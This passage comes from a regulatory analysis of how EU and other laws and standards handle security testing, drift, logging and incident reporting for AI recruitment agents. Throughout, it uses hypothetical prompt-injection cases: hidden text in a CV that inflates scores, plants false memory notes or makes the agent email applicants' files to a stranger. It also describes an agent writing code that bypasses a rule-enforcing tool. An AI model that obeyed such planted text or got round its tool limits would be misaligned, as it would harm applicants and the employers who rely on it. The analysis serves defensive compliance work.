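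Rath reports that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions and that drifting systems completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. Tests with fewer than 50 turns would have caught only a quarter of the cases. All 847 workflows were simulated, including the labels for whether an answer was correct, although Nannini and colleagues call the study empirical and cite it as showing that degradation can be measured. The figures therefore describe drift under the simulation's assumptions and give little evidence of how often deployed agents drift. One of the harms that Rath attributes to drift, more frequent human intervention, is also one of the twelve measures in the drift index, so the index and that harm are partly linked by definition.

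The index would also be a weak security alarm. If a recruitment agent's tool use no longer resembled its original pattern at all, T would be 0. With the other three groups unchanged, the index would be exactly 0.75, which is not below the threshold, so no alarm would sound. An agent that works alone also has no coordination to measure. The provider would do better to watch individual relevant figures, such as the number of emails per search or the number of applicant records read before each email. It should also compare these figures with those from the conformity assessment, since the agent's first 20 interactions in use may already differ from what the provider tested.

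Drift is harder to detect because a model's answers to the same input ordinarily vary. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured this variation. The share of distinct answers was as low as 9% at temperature 0, the least random setting, and as high as 100% at 0.7. The paper tested single questions and answers, and it is still unknown whether long-running systems stabilize or keep getting worse.

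A provider can still measure change despite variation if it knows how large the variation is. For example, it could keep a fixed set of 200 invented CVs and score them again every month. If 8% of the scores (16 CVs) differed by more than five points from a reference score at the assessment, chance alone would usually produce between 9 and 23 such CVs in a month, so 30 would be good evidence of a change. A rise from 8% to 10% would usually go unnoticed, and the provider would need about 1,200 CVs to detect it four times out of five.

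### What would make drift traceable?

Nannini and colleagues want providers to treat the agent's state in use as a versioned part of the system. Providers would save snapshots of the tool list, the memory and the rules on what the agent may do, compare behaviour with the assessed baseline, set thresholds that trigger a review, and follow a written procedure for deciding whether a change meets the definition in Article 3(23). Without such records, they argue, nobody can tell drift from ordinary variation.

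For the recruitment agent, much of this is simple. The provider can rent a fixed model version, store a copy of every tool description and block any description that changes. If the provider also clears the memory after each search, every search starts from the same state. The agent may still take different steps on the same task, as Kaptein and colleagues stress, but the range of behaviour stays the same from one search to the next. Notes build up within a search, so the agent might judge applicant 130 differently from applicant 3, but the provider can test for that by running full-length searches before the sale.

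The conclusion of Nannini and colleagues therefore does not apply to agents with fixed tools and no lasting memory. This is consistent with their wording, which covers only untraceable drift. The provider still has to trust the model company not to change the model or its filters without changing the version name, and its main check on this is to run the fixed CVs every month.

The conclusion may be too strong for agents with a lasting memory, because the memory is text that a person can read, compare and restore. The provider could score the 200 CVs twice, once with the current memory and once with an empty one, and attribute any clear difference to the memory. The conclusion applies most clearly to agents that can write and run code. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that writes its own function for sending email and so bypasses the tool that enforces the rules. The tool list in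 the snapshot would be unchanged, but the agent would have a new ability that nobody assessed. A provider of a hiring product has little reason to let its agent write and run code.

### What a log must contain

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and must support monitoring by the provider and the employer. The Act lists minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, so the recruitment agent's provider decides what to record.

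Suppose hidden text in a CV from March led the agent to save a false note that the employer prefers graduates of one training company. In October, a recruiter notices how often those graduates reach the top five. To explain their scores, an investigator needs the text the model received when it scored them, which includes the note. To trace the note to the CV, she then needs to know when the agent saved it and what the agent had just read.

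| Question | Record that answers it |
|---|---|
| What did the model read? | The full input, including text that people cannot see, and the original file |
| What was the model? | Version, settings and the developer's instructions at that moment |
| What did the agent do? | Every tool call with its contents and result, recorded by the harness |
| Where did a note come from? | The time the agent saved it and the documents it had read by then |
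| What was the agent allowed to do? | Permissions and tool descriptions in force |
| Who approved the action? | The person, what the screen showed, the decision and the reason |

The last row follows Nannini and colleagues, who argue that a provider needs a record of each decision to show that people actually oversaw the agent, not just that the design allowed them to. The investigator cannot replace missing records by rerunning the agent, because the same input may produce a different output. She also cannot rely on the agent's own account, so the harness should write the log where the agent cannot change it. If several agents were involved, their logs need a shared reference number, since Kaptein and colleagues show that two agents can each stay within their permissions and still break a rule together.

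The weak point is log retention. The provider and the employer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, so by October either could lawfully have deleted the log from March. The note would still be in the memory, but nobody could trace it. The provider could keep each log for as long as any note based on it survives, but that would mean storing applicants' data for longer. Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's data protection authority wants strict retention periods for agents' memory. Giving every note an expiry date earlier than its log's would address both traceability and data retention.

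### Duties of the employer and the provider

Article 26 requires the employer to use the agent according to its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it and keep the logs. If the employer has reason to think the agent presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay and stop using the agent. The employer is often the only one who can notice a problem, because it sees the real CVs and rankings. However, CERRE finds no direct duty for someone who modifies a system to tell the original provider. If an employer connects the email tool to an unrestricted mailbox, the provider may therefore not know that its product has changed.

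Under Article 72, the provider must actively collect and analyse data on the agent's performance for as long as it is in use, and evaluate whether it still meets the essential requirements. This is the main way the Act deals with new attacks. The provider's monitoring plan is part of the technical file. The Commission was going to adopt a binding template for the plan, but the July amendment to the Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template. These are due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for recruitment systems begin.

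The Act does not specify how often a provider must repeat its attack tests. A sensible provider would repeat them after every change to the model, tools or instructions, and every few months even if nothing changes, with new attacks each time. It would also ask employers for suspicious CVs. If it hosts the agent, it can then test an attack found at one employer on behalf of all the others.

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authority of the member state where they occurred. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The email that sends 139 applicants' files to a stranger would probably qualify. A false score is less clear, because the employer may not have breached any obligation to an honest applicant who loses an interview to a cheat. Providers need not report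 an attack that fails, or an agent that oversteps its authority without causing such harm, so authorities will learn little from near misses.

The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a link between the agent and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and generally no later than 15 days after the provider, or where applicable the employer, learns of the incident. Without good logs, 15 days may be too short to find the link. The provider must also inform the authorities before altering the agent in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. After a memory attack, the provider will want to delete the false note, so it should save a copy of the memory first. If a model company sells its own recruitment agent, the report usually goes to the AI Office, which passes the information to the national authority.

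### Agents already on the market

Most of these duties will not immediately apply to agents in use today, because Article 111(2) exempts those agents until they undergo "significant changes in their designs", in the original wording reproduced by Springlex. A recruitment agent is exempt if one unit is sold before 2 December 2027, because the European Union's amendment applies the exemption to the type and model, not to each unit. The provider can then keep selling the same agent to new employers for years without a conformity assessment or any evidence of security. The exemption covers operators in general, so the employers would not have the duties in Article 26 either. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030.

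How long the exemption lasts depends on what counts as a significant change. Recital 177 of the Act treats the term as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, but that definition depends on what the provider foresaw in its initial conformity assessment, and these agents never had one. CERRE describes the same difficulty for general-purpose systems, which also lack an assessed baseline. The more convincing reading is that nothing was foreseen in the legal sense, so the first change that affects compliance ends the exemption. Most agents would then lose it when the model company retires their model and the provider has to switch. One could argue instead that the provider's own plans from before the sale should serve as the baseline.

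A provider that wants to keep the exemption therefore has a reason to stay on an old model, even though newer models usually resist hidden instructions better. A provider that runs a freely downloadable model on its own servers could keep using it indefinitely. An employer that buys a recruitment agent in 2028 should ask when the agent first went on sale, because one without a CE mark may be legal.

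## What do other laws and standards add?

An employer that buys a recruitment agent without a CE mark can ask the provider for other evidence of security. The provider may be subject to the EU's general cybersecurity law for software, or hold a certificate for an international standard. If it sells to banks, specialists may already have tested its product by attacking it. Some of this evidence counts under the AI Act, but little of it covers instructions hidden in a CV.

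### A shortcut through the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), or CRA, sets security requirements for hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Manufacturers have had to report exploited flaws since 11 September 2026. The security requirements apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's duties for recruitment systems begin.

A high-risk AI system that is also a CRA product can count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 - 12)*, a reprint of the CRA's opening chapter, gives the conditions in Article 12:

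- The product meets the security requirements in Part I of the CRA's Annex I.
- The manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet Part II of that annex.
- The EU declaration of conformity under the CRA demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires.

The 2026 amendment repeats this rule in a new Article 42(3) of the AI Act. The new paragraph has applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* (2026). According to the preamble in the final text from the Council of the EU (2026), it only makes the link between the two laws more visible.

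The third condition removes much of the benefit, because the provider still has to show that the agent reaches the level Article 15 requires, and only the form changes. The declaration mainly has to contain the product's name, the manufacturer, the standards used and a signature, so the proof would have to come from the CRA's technical documentation, which must include test reports. Article 12 also leaves the AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements in place, so the provider needs separate evidence for those.

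The shortcut does not require an outside assessor either. The AI Act's procedure applies, which for a recruitment agent is internal control. The exception is for products the CRA lists as important or critical, some of which need a third-party assessment. Web browsers are on the list, but an agent is not classed as a browser just because it contains one. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the guidance the Commission adopted in July, explains that only a product's core functionality determines its class.

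Many recruitment agents cannot use the shortcut because they are web services. Orrick reports that the CRA covers software that customers download, install or otherwise receive and run on their own systems, and that remotely run software regularly falls outside it. The European Commission's March draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), still mentioned remote access alongside downloads as a way of supplying software, so advice based on the draft may be out of date. The final guidance isn't binding. An employer that builds an agent purely for its own use probably falls outside the CRA too, because it supplies nothing to the market, but the AI Act still applies.

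If the provider sells recruiters an installable program that depends on the provider's own servers, the CRA covers both the program and the servers. It does not cover cloud services that another company designed and developed on its own responsibility. The rented language model may therefore fall outside the regulated product, even though it is the part that follows the hidden instruction. The provider would then have to treat it as an outside dependency in its risk assessment.

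### Does CRA compliance cover prompt injection?

The CRA's recital on high-risk AI and Recital 77 of the AI Act both say that the risk assessment should cover attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, behaviour or performance, such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks. Neither the CRA's recital nor Annex I mentions prompt injection, but Applicant 87's white text alters the agent's behaviour, so a provider that left it out of the assessment would struggle to show the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

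Several requirements in Annex I fit the attack well. The product must protect data and commands against manipulation the user has not authorised, keep personal data confidential, limit its attack surfaces and reduce the impact of an incident. An email tool that accepts only an applicant's number and an interview time would help with the last three requirements, but it would not prevent a false score.

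Annex I also prohibits selling a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, where the risk assessment makes that requirement applicable. The more workable reading is that the provider must fix the specific attack routes its tests have found. If a hidden text in the test set still raises scores at launch, the provider knows about that vulnerability, even if the overall success rate is only 0.7%. A strict reading would be a problem for every agent that reads text from strangers, because such agents are known to be open to manipulation through that text and nobody can fully remove the weakness.

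According to Orrick's account of residual risk, the manufacturer also must not judge risks by its own tolerance, commercial strategy or cost. If the available measures cannot deal with a risk adequately, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose, for instance by removing the email tool.

The CRA is more specific than the AI Act about repeating tests. Manufacturers must test their products regularly throughout a support period of normally at least five years. Orrick adds that repeating the same tests is not enough, because the manufacturer must also review whether new threats call for new ones. A provider that only reran its original 300 doctored CVs every year would fall short. But the CRA sets no acceptable attack success rate, and the harmonised standards that might set one are also late. The Official Journal had cited none of them as of 27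 July, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026).

The CRA's reporting duty already applies, even to products sold before December 2027. Once a manufacturer becomes aware that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, it has 24 hours to send an early warning, 72 hours to send a fuller notification, and 14 days after a fix to send a final report. The reports go to the national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. If a CV made an installed recruitment agent email 139 files to a stranger today, the agent's provider would probably have to report the attack, more than a year before the AI Act's incident rules apply to such agents.

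### Certification under Article 42

In Osborne Clarke's text of Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a high-risk system is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it has a certificate or statement of conformity from an EU scheme under the Cybersecurity Act, the 2019 regulation that created a European system of security certification. The presumption applies only if the Official Journal has published the scheme's reference, and only "in so far as" the certificate covers those requirements.

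The EU has not adopted a certification scheme written for AI agents. Its first scheme, EUCC, builds on the Common Criteria, an international method for evaluating products such as smart cards and security chips. The manufacturer lists the security properties it claims, often using a standard template for the product type, and an accredited laboratory checks them. If the recruitment agent's provider claimed only that the agent's login and encryption work, a certificate would cover those features but not the agent's handling of hidden text. An evaluator could check a claim that no tool can send out an applicant's file, but would find it hard to certify that a model never follows a planted instruction.

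A future certification scheme could do more if it specified which attacks to test, the attacker's budget and the acceptable result, and if certificates expired when the model changed. Without those details, buyers could easily think a certificate covers the whole agent when it covers only the software around the model.

### Attacks on live banking systems

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU since January 2025, and it contains the most demanding legal model for security testing. Article 26 requires firms that the authorities select to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. Testers attack the live systems behind the firm's critical or important functions, using scenarios based on intelligence about real attackers.

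A specialist firm first researches who might attack the bank and how. The bank's small control team then chooses at least three scenarios, and the supervising authority approves the scope. The testers attack for at least twelve weeks without the bank's defenders knowing. Afterwards, attackers and defenders review the attack together, and the bank draws up a plan to fix what the testers found. The authority attests only that the test followed the rules, not that the bank passed. The largest banks must hire outside testers. Other banks may use their own staff under certain conditions, but must hire outsiders for at least every third test.

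An agent that helps decide loan applications could be subject to such a test, because lending is a core function of a bank. The recruitment agent probably would not be, since a bank can keep operating if hiring stops for a week. But an employer could use the same method voluntarily. Researchers would look for people who sell doctored CVs and collect the hidden text they use. Testers would then use that text in an application for a real vacancy through the public website, without the recruiters knowing. The test would show whether the model followed the hidden text. It would also show whether a recruiter noticed the score or approved the invitation, which is hard to learn from a sealed test.

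The testers would need a rule to stop before any real applicant's file leaves the company, and the control team would need a way to halt the agent. The test also produces little statistical evidence. If three independent attempts all failed, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be 63%. Twelve weeks of adaptive work is far more informative than three attempts, but it still cannot support a claim about the success rate. Three years is also a long time for an agent whose model may change several times a year.

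DORA gives banks a power that a recruitment provider lacks, because contracts for technology services that support critical or important functions must oblige the supplier to take part in these tests. A bank could therefore require the company behind its loan agent to cooperate, whereas the AI Act leaves the details of technical access to a written agreement. The bank's attestation has no formal effect under the AI Act, but the agent's provider could put the test findings in its technical file if the bank agreed to share them.

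### South Korea and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that evaluate people for jobs or loans. A company must check in advance whether its system falls into this class and can ask the science ministry to confirm. If it does, the company must run a risk management plan, explain results as far as is technically feasible, protect users, ensure human supervision, and keep documents on these measures. The Act encourages outside verification but does not require it. It also does not require security tests for high-impact systems, though a risk management plan that ignored hidden instructions would be hard to defend. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly €20,000, and the government announced it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

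Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI was the closest American counterpart to the AI Act, but it never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The new law will start on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, and it requires transparency, documentation and certain rights for the people affected.

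The replacement also removed the duties most likely to produce security evidence. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists impact assessments and the risk management framework among the duties removed, although Goodwin considers the law's protections far from gutted. Neither version required attack tests, so an employer in Denver could comply with the new law while using a recruitment agent that nobody had tested against attacks. But the old law gave companies a legal reason to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 and a risk framework from the US standards institute NIST by pointing to both documents. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, only the attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

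### Medical devices in the United States

Colorado's new law has exceptions for medical devices supervised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) notes. The FDA's rules are much closer to a security test requirement. Under section 524B of the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the maker of a device that contains software and can connect to the internet must give the FDA a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of software components. The maker must also have processes that provide reasonable assurance that the device is secure.

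The FDA's guidance on premarket cybersecurity describes the tests the agency expects, including penetration tests. Penetration test reports should cover the testers' independence and skill, the duration of testing, the methods and the findings. The guidance would apply to an agent that suggests diagnoses from patient records if it legally counts as a device. It does not bind manufacturers, but few will ignore it because they need the FDA's agreement before they can sell. A 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices adds AI-specific threats such as data poisoning, model evasion and data leakage. Neither document sets an acceptable success rate for attacks.

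FDA staff read the test report before a device is sold, but nobody outside the company does this for a recruitment agent in the EU. When the FDA approves an AI device, it can also approve a plan for later changes, and the manufacturer may then make changes that follow the plan without a new application. The AI Act also lets providers plan changes in advance, but a recruitment provider approves its own plan.

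### What ISO and ETSI standards can prove

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, impact assessments and regular internal reviews. Accredited firms can certify an organisation against it, so a provider may well show this certificate to an employer. The auditor checks whether the provider has a process for assessing risks and follows it, but does not test the recruitment agent by attacking it. A provider could therefore keep its certificate while its agent follows instructions in hidden text. The certificate also gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

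ISO/IEC 27090 covers threats to AI systems and measures against them. It was still a draft in 2025, and it offers guidance rather than requirements, so it cannot be used for certification. A provider can use it to check its threat list for gaps and to argue that its measures reflect the state of the art.

ETSI EN 304 223 is more useful for assessing the agent itself. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, developed it from a British government code of practice. It sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems from design to retirement. It requires developers to test a system's security before release and recommends independent testers with relevant skills. It also calls for least privilege, which would limit the recruitment agent's database account. An assessor can check most of these points, but the standard does not specify how many attacks an agent must withstand,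 so a developer could test with ten doctored CVs or ten thousand. Although it is a European Standard, following it creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

### NIST's work on agents

NIST's work focuses most closely on agents, but it is the least finished. In January 2026, CAISI, the NIST body that had shown how much new attacks can raise hijacking rates, published a request for information on agent security. It asked companies and researchers about ways to measure security, ways to limit what agents can do, and threats such as indirect prompt injection. The answers can inform later guidance, but the request places no duty on anyone. In February, CAISI launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent security and identity. Providers cannot conform to the initiative itself, but some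 of its results may become standards they can use.

NIST's control overlays would give an assessor something concrete to check. An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies have to use, and adapts them to one kind of system. NIST's concept paper of August 2025 proposed overlays for five uses of AI, including single agents and multi-agent systems. The catalogue already contains least privilege, logging and penetration testing, so an overlay could explain how each applies when a model chooses the tool calls. For the recruitment agent, it might turn "restrict access" into a rule about which records the agent can open while it handles a stranger's CV.

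An assessment against such an overlay could show that the controls exist and work as described. It would measure how often the model gives applicant 87 a false score only if the overlay required that test and specified the attacks. Private firms could use the overlays voluntarily, and American buyers might write them into contracts, but the overlays would have no formal status under the AI Act.

| Regime or standard | Security test required | Who tests | Legal effect |
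|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Regular tests, with no pass mark | The manufacturer, plus an outside body for some important and critical products | Counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if the conditions in Article 12 hold |
| Certificate under Article 42(2) of the AI Act | Depends on the scheme, and none exists for agents | Under EUCC, an accredited laboratory | Presumption of conformity, as far as the certificate covers Article 15 |
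| DORA | Attacks on live systems at least every three years, for selected firms | Specialist testers, usually from outside | Binding on the financial firm, no formal effect under the AI Act |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | None specified for high-impact AI | Nobody, unless the company chooses to | Binding in South Korea, with low fines |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | None | Nobody | Binding from 1 January 2027, unless a court challenge delays it |
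| FDA rules for connected devices | Penetration tests, which the guidance recommends | The manufacturer or its contractor, and the FDA reviews the report | Needed for sale in the US, no formal effect under the AI Act |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No attack test of the product | A certification firm audits the organisation | Voluntary, no presumption |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | None, guidance only | Nobody | Voluntary, no presumption |
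| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security tests before release, with no pass mark | The developer and the operator, preferably with independent testers | Voluntary, no presumption |
| NIST control overlays for agents | Could include penetration tests | The organisation that uses them, or its assessor | Voluntary for private firms, no presumption |
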